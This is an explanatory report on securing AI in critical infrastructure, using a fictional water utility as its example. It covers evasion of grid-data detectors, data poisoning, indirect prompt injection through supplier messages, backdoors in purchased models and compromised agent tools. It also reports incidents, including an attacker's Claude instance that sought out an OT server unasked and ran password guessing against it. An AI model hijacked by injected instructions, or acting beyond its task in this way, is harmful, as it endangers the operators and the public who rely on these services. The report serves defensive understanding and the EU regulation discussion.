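# AI security duties for critical infrastructure operators: secure-by-design, red-teaming and incident response

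## What is critical infrastructure, and what does AI change about its security?

Critical infrastructure is the equipment, facilities and information systems behind services that a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, drinking water, transport, payments and hospitals. In the United States, a 2001 statute that is still in force defines it by the harm its loss would cause, covering physical and virtual systems so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy or public health. The European Union's directive on the resilience of critical entities focuses on the service instead. It treats infrastructure as critical when an essential service needs it, and a service as essential when it is crucial to vital functions of society, economic activity, public health and safety, or the environment.

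The idea goes back to the years between the world wars, when American and British strategists speculated that bombing an enemy's industry might win a war cheaply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a report from the research arm of the US Congress. Deciding what counts as critical has never been easy. By 2006 the US government's national list had swollen to 77,069 assets, petting zoos among them. Federal agencies now divide the field into 16 sectors, and private companies own much of what those sectors contain. Day-to-day security is therefore largely the work of the operator, the organisation that owns or runs the service. (Engineers also use "operator" for the person at the control desk; "control-room staff" avoids the confusion.)

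### Information technology and operational technology

An operator runs two kinds of computer systems. Information technology (IT) handles information, such as email, billing and customer records. Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical equipment, such as pumps, circuit breakers and railway signals.

Security programmes for IT typically put confidentiality first, then integrity (nobody has improperly altered the data), then availability (the system works when people need it). The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts safety first for OT, followed by availability, integrity and confidentiality. For example, locking a console after five wrong passwords makes sense in a payroll office, but it could hurt people in a control room, where somebody may have seconds to shut a valve. NIST regards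 any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable.

OT is also hard to patch. Office computers usually get security updates promptly and often automatically, but an update to a plant's control software has to pass tests by both the vendor and the operator. Installing it may mean stopping the process, which staff have to schedule days or weeks ahead. OT often lasts 10 to 15 years and sometimes more than 20, compared with three to five for typical IT equipment, so many plants depend on machines whose makers no longer issue patches. Some controllers have no anti-malware software available, and the best an operator can do is put a firewall that inspects traffic in front of them.

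Chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants typically have a further layer, the safety instrumented system, which uses its own sensors, logic and actuators to bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a set threshold. Engineers traditionally kept it apart from the ordinary controls, but some newer designs let the two communicate. It is one kind of failsafe, a mechanism that puts a process into a safe state, or switches it to conventional or manual control, when a component fails.

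AI comes on top of older weaknesses that many operators have yet to fix. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reported that recent attacks on hundreds of American water systems hit many devices that had default passwords or none and should never have been on the internet. They also lacked segmentation, which keeps a compromise in one part of a network from spreading freely to another.

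### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers commonly describe an operator's networks with the Purdue Model, which divides them into levels from the machinery up to head office. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in six other countries, gives examples of AI for every level.

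| Level | What is there | Example of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors | Sensor readings become training data for models higher up |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that run one process | A lightweight model inside the controller flags abnormal readings or balances loads |
| 2: local supervision | The screens and software through which staff watch and steer a process | A model looks for early signs of equipment trouble and alerts staff |
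| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems for the whole site, including the historian, a database of past readings | A model predicts which machines will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Ordinary corporate IT | Language models and agents streamline office work; other models analyse plant and office data together |

An AI-enabled operational technology (OT) system is an OT system or network with at least one AI component. The component's network level alone is a poor guide to the danger. For example, a model in the business network may need data from the plant, and if it fetches that data through a standing connection, an intruder who takes over the model gains a new way into the plant.

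The risk also depends on the kind of AI. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Predictive models, which CISA places mostly at levels 0 to 3, turn readings into a number or a label, such as the days until a bearing fails or whether flow is "normal" or "abnormal". Their effect on a physical process depends on who or what receives the output. Inside a controller, a wrong label might move a valve before anybody has seen it. On a maintenance planner's screen, the same mistake leads to a needless repair or an unexpected breakdown.

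A large language model (LLM) reads and writes text, so it can affect a physical process only through a person who believes its output or software that runs that output as a command. Developers usually build some randomness into its answers, so the same question can produce different replies. This makes it a poor fit for plants. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), an outline of planned NIST advice on AI in critical infrastructure, lists deterministic behaviour (same input, same output) and fail-safe operation among the sector's stringent requirements. CISA says LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT).

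An AI agent is software in which a model, usually an LLM, chooses and carries out actions with limited human intervention. It acts through tools such as an email account, a database or a work-order system, and it can do whatever its permissions allow. An agent with read access to a document store can leak documents, and one with an engineer's login to the control system could reprogram a pump.

### A fictional water utility

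A hypothetical water utility supplies a medium-sized city through several dozen pumps and has bought two AI systems.

The first is a maintenance model at level 3. Sensors on each pump record vibration, temperature and motor current, and the historian stores the readings. The model compares them with the readings that preceded past failures and ranks the pumps by how soon each will need maintenance. It can read the historian but cannot send commands to the pumps.

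The second is an LLM agent in the business network. It reads messages from suppliers about delivery dates, substitute parts and service bulletins, looks up the maintenance model's ranking, and drafts work orders. A human planner approves each order before a crew goes out. Under EU law, the utility is the deployer, the party that uses an AI system. The vendors are the providers, which place the systems on the market or put them into service under their own names.

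Neither system can open a valve, but together they influence which pumps get repaired. A few bad repair decisions at one station could leave a district without water pressure.

### How attackers reach a model

Conventional intruders look for bugs in the code or weak passwords. AI adds attacks that arrive through data and can work even when a system has neither weakness. The NIST (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning separates those made during training from those made once the model is in use.

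In an evasion attack, which belongs to the second group, the attacker alters a model's input so that the model misreads it. For example, a power grid company estimates the state of its network from meter readings and checks that the readings are consistent with one another. Let *H* be the matrix that converts the network's state into the readings it should produce. An attacker who adds the false quantities *a* = *Hc* to the readings shifts the estimated state by *c*, but the readings remain consistent, so the check does not detect the attack. A machine-learning detector can catch many such attacks. On a standard 14-node test grid, *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) reports a detector that scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms. The score fell to 0.33 when the attacker also shaped the false readings to get past the detector.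 *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025), which used attack data from a water-treatment testbed, describes "blind spots" among the training examples of such detectors.

In data poisoning, which comes earlier, the attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from or draws on to change its behaviour. At the water utility, an intruder who can write to the historian might relabel old records so that the vibration of a failing bearing counts as normal. This has no effect until the vendor retrains the model, which then raises no alarm for the fault the intruder chose. Poisoning can also be accidental, for instance when a badly calibrated sensor feeds months of wrong readings into the training set.

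Prompt injection is an attack specific to language models. The attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, so that it follows them instead of its user's. This works because an LLM receives instructions and data through the same channel. NIST likens the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker never interacts with the model and only plants text where the model will later find it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) observes that many LLM applications have no reliable way to separate instructions from data. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests whether agents that help run computer networks will operate a network tool when the only authorisation for it appears in an untrusted document they read, such as a fault ticket, log or runbook (a written operating procedure). The water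 utility's agent has the same exposure, since anyone who can send it a supplier message can try to give it instructions.

The last route is through a supplier. An attacker can tamper with a model before the operator buys it, and researchers have found that hidden behaviours in a ready-made model can persist after further training on the buyer's own data. An attacker can also compromise the tools an agent uses. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from ASD's ACSC (Australia's national cyber security centre) and allied agencies, describes an imaginary procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor third-party tool that the agent uses and inherits the agent's permissions. The attacker then changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions.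 The utility's agent has fewer permissions, but a compromised parts catalogue could still put the wrong component into every work order the agent drafts.

Operators cannot just wait for a patch against such attacks. Cryptographers can prove some systems secure under stated conditions, but NIST points out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning methods, so the main evidence for most defences is that they have worked so far. One common defence is the guardrail, a filter or rule around a model that blocks or changes its inputs, outputs or actions.

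### Failures without an attacker

AI systems can fail in many ways without being attacked. One is model drift, a loss of accuracy as real conditions move away from those in the training data. If the utility fits new impellers, its pumps will vibrate differently, and a model trained on the old ones may raise alarms about sound pumps or miss failing ones. LLMs also produce plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations. For example, the agent might write a work order with a part number that no manufacturer has ever used.

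When real faults are rare, most of an accurate model's alarms can still be false. Suppose the maintenance model makes 10,000 checks a day, and 10 of them involve a pump that is about to fail. The model catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which is about 100 false alarms. Only about one alarm in twelve is real. Staff lose time and attention chasing the false alarms, and may come to ignore the real ones.

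The opposite habit, overreliance, is as serious. People who trust a model stop looking for what it might have missed, and after some years may no longer know how to run the equipment without it. They may also struggle to tell why a model has gone wrong, since its reasoning is often hard to inspect. A planner, for example, may be unable to tell poisoning from drift.

### The three duties and their legal force

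Governments and security agencies ask operators for three kinds of work: secure-by-design, red-teaming and incident response. Secure-by-design means building security into a product from the start, so that users don't have to add it later. An operator that buys its AI does this mostly by choosing products carefully and specifying the security it needs. For example, the water utility could insist on an agent whose account can draft work orders but never approve them.

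Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find ways to make a system fail. A tester might send the agent fifty supplier messages with hidden instructions and count how often it follows them. If it does so in ten, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach their stated goal) is 20%. Incident response is the planned work of detecting, containing, investigating and recovering from an attack or failure. For the maintenance model, that includes knowing who may switch it off and how crews will set their priorities the morning after a shutdown.

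How far any of this binds an operator depends on whether it comes from a law, a standard or guidance. A law is compulsory, and an authority can enforce it. The EU's directive on critical entities binds operators indirectly, by obliging member states to make them comply. For example, an operator that its government has identified as critical must assess its risks within nine months of being notified. A standard is a technical specification that a standards body publishes, such as IEC 61511 for safety instrumented systems. It becomes compulsory when a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. Guidance is advice. CISA's document on AI in OT, for example, includes a disclaimer that it imposes no requirements and that following it is voluntary.

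The verb usually shows whether a provision is law ("shall" or "must") or guidance ("should"). A contract can make a recommendation binding. If a water utility copies a line of CISA's advice into its purchase terms and the vendor signs, the vendor has to comply with it.

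## What attacks and failures have occurred?

In nearly every documented incident involving both AI and critical infrastructure, the AI was the attacker's tool. Public accounts of an operator's own AI being attacked, or failing by itself, are very rare. The case for securing that AI therefore rests more on laboratory tests and engineering judgement than on past harm.

### Attacks on AI that an operator runs

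There appears to be no well-documented public case of an attacker poisoning, evading or hijacking an AI component in the operational technology of a power, water or transport operator. The closest evidence comes from ordinary business networks. Microsoft (2026) investigated three break-ins at organisations whose names and sectors it did not disclose. In each, the intruders attacked the software around an AI model rather than the model itself.

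One victim ran a gateway, a program that passes requests from a company's applications to outside AI providers and stores the keys used to charge those requests to the company's accounts. The intruders copied the keys, read the gateway's database and used the machine to mine cryptocurrency. Another victim ran a tool that lets a language model search company documents. The intruders altered it to send them each new key as staff entered it. The last victim ran a workflow automation system, which the intruders used to run commands and again mine cryptocurrency. Microsoft describes no physical effects. But the fictional water utility's agent might well reach its model through a similar gateway, and anyone who controlled that gateway could spend the utility's money and perhaps read its supplier messages.

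Criminals have also used prompt injection outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which reports on attackers the company caught using its Claude models, describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated test environment. This gave the criminal the vendor's working keys for several companies' models. The criminal then tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days. These attacks did not target utilities, but utilities buy AI from vendors, and credentials stolen from a vendor may also give attackers access to its customers' systems.

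In December 2025 a group known as ELECTRUM, which had cut power in Ukraine a decade earlier, attacked small, scattered energy sites in Poland and the systems that manage renewable power. Lee (2026), who heads the industrial security company Dragos, points out in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that companies are deploying AI to optimise this same infrastructure. Lee does not report that the attack affected any AI systems.

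### AI that failed without an attacker

The published material on AI in OT consists mostly of warnings. Inside Telecom's *CISA, Five Eyes Partners Guidance on AI Integration in OT Systems*, for instance, lists model drift, poor training data and floods of false alarms as hazards, but gives no example of a plant where they caused damage.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial model meant to warn hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, the model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was right. The study shows that the model was unreliable, but it did not measure deaths, so it does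 not show how many patients the model harmed.

An AI service can also fail because its supplier stops providing it. In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). An operator that relied on such a model to run a plant would need another way to run it, and many would struggle. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours (reported by The IT Nerd, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, 2026).

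### Attackers who use AI against operators

The record here is much fuller, though most of it comes from companies that sell AI or security. Anthropic can see what its customers do with its models. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyses files from an intrusion at a Mexican water utility. Five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) issued a joint warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). The rest is journalism: SiliconANGLE (2025) on an espionage campaign, TechRadar on water systems in Minnesota, and two Axios articles by Sabin (2026), *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* and *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*.

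| Date | Target | What AI did | Physical effect | Who established it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed November 2025 | About 30 organisations, some in finance and chemicals | 80 to 90% of the work of an espionage campaign; few intrusions succeeded | None reported | Anthropic, via SiliconANGLE |
| January to February 2026 | Water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico | Planned the intrusion, wrote the tools and picked out a route towards the plant | None; the attempt on OT failed | Gambit Security and Dragos |
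| Between December 2025 and August 2026 | Unnamed energy company | Helped criminals steal data for extortion | None confirmed; the intruders claimed control over home car chargers | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | OT of 30 community water systems in Minnesota | Not established | Changed water pressure and precautionary boil-water notices in some US towns | US officials and press, via TechRadar and Sabin |
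| Summer 2026 | A British power plant | Not established | Reported four-day shutdown, with no effect on wider supply | The Telegraph, via Sabin |
| August 2026 | Siemens controllers at US sites | Wrote scripts for breaking into them | None reported | NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA |
| October and November 2026 | Refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets, then elsewhere in Europe | Not established | Disrupted refrigeration | Press and security companies, via Sabin |

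Nobody has confirmed a physical effect in any incident where investigators are sure that AI played a large part. AI's role is unclear in the incidents where pumps, freezers or a power plant went wrong.

The Monterrey case is the best documented, because researchers at Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files. The unknown attacker compromised 11 Mexican government organisations as well as the utility, according to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. Dragos analysed more than 350 of the recovered items, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker used Claude to plan and carry out the intrusion, and OpenAI's GPT models to sort the data collected.

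Once the attacker was inside the utility's business network, Claude surveyed the machines there and found a server that passes data between the plant and the office, though nobody had asked it to look for operational technology. It rated the server a valuable target, researched the vendor's documentation, listed likely passwords and ran an automated guessing attack on the login page. The guesses failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got into the plant by another route.

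According to Dragos, none of the techniques was new, and the attacker showed no real knowledge of industrial systems. AI cut the time needed to build tools from days or weeks to hours, and it had enough general knowledge to recognise a plant when it found one. Dragos concluded that current models give attackers no new capability specific to OT. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), another vendor's industrial security team, said that attacks using AI at most stages, like the one in Mexico, were still extremely rare.

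In August, US agencies jointly warned that attackers were using internet scanning services to find exposed Siemens controllers, and AI to write scripts that pass for ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts could read and change a controller's memory and program. The agencies named energy, water, chemicals, food, critical manufacturing and commercial facilities as the main targets, and judged that the attackers were probably studying sites and testing methods so they could disrupt the sites later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University likewise described the activity as mostly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

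Those scripts may be connected to the water attacks of the same summer. Sabin reported that US officials said hackers were aiming an AI-generated script at a type of device that had played a key role in the attacks. That makes AI's involvement plausible, but does not show that AI changed the water pressure in any town. Monitum OT's *Dragos says Iran-linked water utility malware was simple and likely AI-written* (2026) makes a slightly stronger claim, but it relays another outlet's account of Dragos's view and gives no technical detail.

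It is also unclear whether AI played a role in the European refrigeration attacks. Recorded Future, a company that tracks hacking groups, found signs that an Iranian group had built AI into its working systems, including traffic to servers that host Claude. Sabin reported that the company believes this group or an affiliate was probably behind the attacks, but has not linked the group's systems to them or determined whether AI was involved. An Israeli investigator thought AI had helped the attackers understand the equipment.

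It is plausible that AI has contributed to the rise in attacks. The security company Claroty told Sabin that it had used AI to repeat six months of manual research on the refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports controlled tests in which Claude helped develop attacks on controllers that water utilities use. AI is thus making it easier to get the knowledge needed to attack obscure equipment, even if the weaknesses are old ones such as default passwords. But AI may not be the main reason for the rise in attacks. Claroty's Sean Tufts gave more weight to the war between the United States and Iran, which has made Iranian hackers less restrained.

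### Less time to patch

AI also helps people find and exploit software flaws, which affects even operators that don't use AI. When a vendor publishes a patch, anyone can compare the old and new code. The changes point to the weakness, which remains in every unpatched copy. Turning this information into a working attack used to take skilled people some time. YAC News' *AI now hacks on its own* (2026) reported that Google had found an AI system doing this without human help.

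Suppose a vendor discloses a flaw today and a water utility can't install the patch until its next planned shutdown, in 30 days. The utility is exposed for 10 days if attackers need 20 days to build a working attack, and for 28 days if they need only two, even though its staff work just as fast in both cases.

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Security researchers found two critical flaws in it during audits with OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's maintainers issued emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), because many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before sites were fixed. By 26 October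 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK, in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), found no reports of mass exploitation.

Defenders found these flaws first, and the worst did not happen. But many plants need much longer than five days to test an update and schedule a shutdown, because a utility can't take its pumps offline for a weekend the way it could its billing website.

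In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. It withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of a leap in the model's hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The jump in exploitation is more worrying for an operator with a known, unpatched flaw.

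The lead was short because on 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A programme like Glasswing also protects a plant only after the plant installs the resulting patches.

Attackers are also targeting the firewalls that protect unpatched controllers. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that ran AI agents around the clock to search network appliance software for unknown flaws. One workflow identified more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. According to Sabin, the Iranian group that Recorded Future tracks targeted firewalls protecting industrial networks in six Middle Eastern countries between August and October 2026.

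### How many operators use AI in OT?

There is little solid data on how widely critical infrastructure operators have adopted AI. Lee writes that manufacturers, electric grids and data centres are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, where its output acts directly on equipment, and that some companies are exploring AI agents for mining and for battery, solar and wind farms. But he doesn't say how many, and his company sells the monitoring he recommends they buy first. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure, government and security. Such discussions can show what practitioners worry about, but they can't be used to estimate a rate of adoption.

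The lack of known attacks on operators' AI is hard to interpret unless we know how many operators use it. A clean record would mean very little if only fifty water utilities in the world had AI in their control systems, but it would be fairly reassuring if five thousand had used it for years.

### Why the record undercounts

Some cases are never published because of confidentiality, and others are published with little detail. Microsoft and Anthropic don't name most of the victims in the incidents they publish, so outsiders can't check whether one of Microsoft's three victims was, for example, a power company. The Monterrey intrusion became public in such detail only because researchers obtained the attacker's files. Anthropic sees only attackers who use its own models, and an attacker who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no trace with any developer.

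Incident reporting forms and databases are not much help either. The joint warning on Siemens controllers lists the details victims should report: the date, time and place, the type of activity, the number of people affected, the equipment used and a contact. The list does not include whether either side used AI. Legal reporting duties are separate and fragmented. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor dedicated to AI incidents. Its entry on Monterrey, OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of a news article, a method that will miss anything journalists do not hear about.

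Other errors overstate AI's role in attacks. Security companies have a commercial interest in alarming findings, and neat, well-commented code can look AI-written when it is not. Microsoft noticed these traits in several of the malicious programs it examined, but declined to conclude who or what had written them.

The largest gap in the evidence is probably inside the plant. Lee says that too many industrial organisations record too little OT activity to work out what happened in an incident, when or why. Poor records are especially damaging when AI is attacked, because a poisoned model and a drifting one can make the same mistakes. If the water utility's maintenance model started to miss failing bearings, the utility would most likely ask the vendor to retrain it on fresh data. That might fix the problem, but unless somebody had kept the old model and its training records, nobody would learn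 that there had been an attack.

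## What does European Union law require?

Four EU laws cover most of an operator's security duties. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The NIS2 Directive covers cybersecurity in important sectors, and the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive covers other disruptions, such as floods and sabotage. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for the hardware and software that manufacturers sell. The two Acts are regulations, which apply directly in every member state, while the two directives apply to operators through national laws.

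Only the AI Act has requirements written specifically for AI, and those for infrastructure do not start until December 2027. Until then, an operator's duty to secure its AI comes mainly from NIS2, whose list of security measures does not mention AI.

### When infrastructure AI is high-risk

The AI Act's heaviest requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems. Most operators will fall under them through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in managing road traffic, running critical digital infrastructure, or supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. It does not cover hospitals, banks or railways, but other entries cover some hospital and bank uses, such as emergency triage and credit scoring.

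AI can also be high-risk because of the product it is part of. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, the AI must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must require a third-party assessment. Some medical devices and lifts meet both conditions. For aircraft, trains and, since July 2026, machinery, the AI Act leaves almost all the detailed requirements to each sector's own laws.

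Point 2 depends on the meaning of "safety component". The original definition covered any component that fulfils a safety function, and any whose failure endangers people or property. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed it. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control no longer qualifies. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, a program that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown is likely to be a safety component, while one that reduces a factory's energy use is not.

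The change is smaller than it looks because the Omnibus keeps the part of the definition that covers systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. Such a system is still a safety component, even if its vendor sells it as an efficiency tool.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would narrow the category further. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by another law firm, McCann FitzGerald, the guidelines treat a system as high-risk under point 2 only if the organisation using it is a designated "critical entity" under the CER Directive. Point 2 itself contains no such condition. On this reading, the same pressure monitor could be high-risk at one water company but not at a neighbouring one. The vendor might not know which companies are designated, since operators need not disclose this. Instead of disclosing its designation, an operator can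 write the high-risk requirements into its purchase documents.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

Some of the Commission's examples are also hard to reconcile. Its help site, the AI Act Service Desk, classifies a system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdowns. The site excludes such a system if it detects anomalies so that a person can check them, because this merely enriches the person's decision. A vendor could describe many products either way. The site also excludes some tools partly because the infrastructure can function without them. But the Act's own explanation, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that safety components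 are by nature "not necessary in order for the system to function". The site's example of a high-risk bridge monitor fits that explanation, since the bridge works without it.

Components intended solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. The Service Desk gives the example of a tool that looks for intruders on a grid's communication networks and alerts security staff. This leaves a gap, because attackers have a strong reason to fool such tools. For instance, the detector of false grid readings described earlier might be exempt if its vendor sold it only to catch intruders, but it might well be high-risk if sold to keep the grid stable.

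### The water utility's two systems

The utility's maintenance model is probably not high-risk. It ranks pumps for repair and cannot send them commands, much like the gas-pipeline maintenance tool that the Service Desk excludes from the high-risk category. But that example assumes that existing safety systems continue to work independently. McCann FitzGerald reports that the guidelines do treat detecting maintenance needs as a safety function when failing to act on those needs could directly compromise the infrastructure.

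Whether the model is high-risk depends on what else protects the pumps. With automatic cut-outs and routine inspections in place, a failing bearing that the model misses will usually mean a repair bill. If the vendor sells the model as a replacement for the inspections, the same miss could leave a district without water, and the case for calling the model high-risk is much stronger.

The LLM agent is a clearer case because reading supplier messages and drafting work orders for a planner to approve is user assistance and automation. The vendor's description still matters, because classification starts from the purpose given in the instructions, technical documents and advertising. The law firm William Fry points out that if a system's broad purpose includes one high-risk use, the whole system is high-risk. A vendor that also advertised the agent for deciding when to shut off a contaminated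 main could therefore make the whole agent high-risk.

As described, neither system would have to meet the Act's security requirements, although an attacker could poison the first and inject instructions into the second. For these two systems, the Act mainly requires the utility to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. The Omnibus clarifies that the utility need not guarantee any individual's level of knowledge.

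### What the provider and the operator must each do

Suppose the utility, which its government has designated a critical entity, also buys an AI system that monitors pressure in the mains and warns staff when a drop could let contaminated groundwater into the pipes. The Service Desk lists AI pressure sensors for drinking water as high-risk. The Act divides the work as follows.

| Matter | Provider (the vendor) | Deployer (the utility) |
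|---|---|---|
| Use | Write clear instructions, including the system's accuracy and known risks | Follow the instructions |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Data | Train and test on data that meets set quality criteria | Ensure that input data under its control is relevant and representative |
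| Monitoring | Collect and analyse performance data after sale | Watch the system in use; if it presents a risk, suspend it and tell the provider and the authority |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 15 contains the security requirements, which apply to the provider. A high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. It must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Act suggests using backups and fail-safe plans to achieve this. It must also resist outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance.

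The article requires the provider to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to and control several attacks specific to AI: data poisoning, the poisoning of ready-made components, inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection is not listed. It probably counts as this kind of input, but the Act dates from 2024 and its wording fits image classifiers better than agents.

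Article 15 of the AI Act sets no numerical minimum for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. If a vendor's pressure monitor misses one manipulated reading in twenty, the Act contains no threshold for judging that error rate. Providers of the critical infrastructure systems covered by Annex III, point 2 also assess their own compliance, without an outside body. A utility that wants independent testing will have to ask for it in the contract.

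The operator's duties are in Article 26, which has no equivalent of Article 15. It does not require the utility to red-team the monitor or segment the network around it. The AI Act requires those steps only if the vendor's instructions include them. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. If the vendor retrains a model a year after an intruder poisoned its data, the utility could lawfully have deleted the relevant logs before the damage shows.

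Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must normally assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure systems under point 2 of Annex III, and the Omnibus did not change that exemption. A water utility would therefore not have to assess the pressure monitor, but it would have to assess an AI system that screens job applicants, which the annex lists separately.

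### When an operator becomes the provider

An operator that builds its own AI and puts it into service under its own name is the provider. An operator also becomes the provider if it puts its name on somebody else's high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system in a way that makes it high-risk.

The last of these is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose the utility is short of staff, cancels its pump inspections, and starts to rely on the maintenance model as its main protection against a loss of pressure, which the vendor never intended. If this new use makes the model a safety component, the utility becomes the provider. It then has to prepare technical documentation, run a risk-management system and show that the model meets Article 15, even though it may know very little about how the vendor trained the model.

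The Omnibus requires the original provider to help the utility by handing over adequate technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. But these duties do not apply if the provider clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. Careful vendors will probably put that in their standard terms, and the utility would then have to comply without their help or stop the high-risk use.

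A company that sells a high-risk monitor built on another company's model must have a written agreement with that company about the information, access and help the seller needs to comply. This requirement does not apply to free and open-source tools, except for general-purpose models such as the LLMs behind most agents.

### The timetable, and the dispute over the delay

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which came into force a few days earlier, postponed them.

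| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act: AI literacy |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers' reporting duties |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk systems under Annex III, including infrastructure |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: the remaining duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | AI Act: deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

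The official reason for the delay was that the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell providers how to comply, and many governments had not set up the authorities to supervise providers. According to the Omnibus's preamble, starting on time would have raised costs without justification. The Commission's guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, but the draft did not come out until May. More than 110 European businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

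Opponents worried mostly about people's rights. In November 2025, more than 120 civil-society groups and trade unions condemned the Commission's wider package of digital reforms as a historic rollback of digital rights. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about postponing the core high-risk rules while AI was changing so fast, and asked legislators to keep the delay short.

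For infrastructure, the exemption for existing systems may matter more than the sixteen-month delay. A high-risk system already on the market before the start date does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so one lawful sale before that date also exempts identical units sold later. A vendor that sells its first pressure monitor in November 2027 can still sell identical ones in 2032. Some of these could still be running in the 2040s without ever having met Article 15, because operational technology stays in service for so long.

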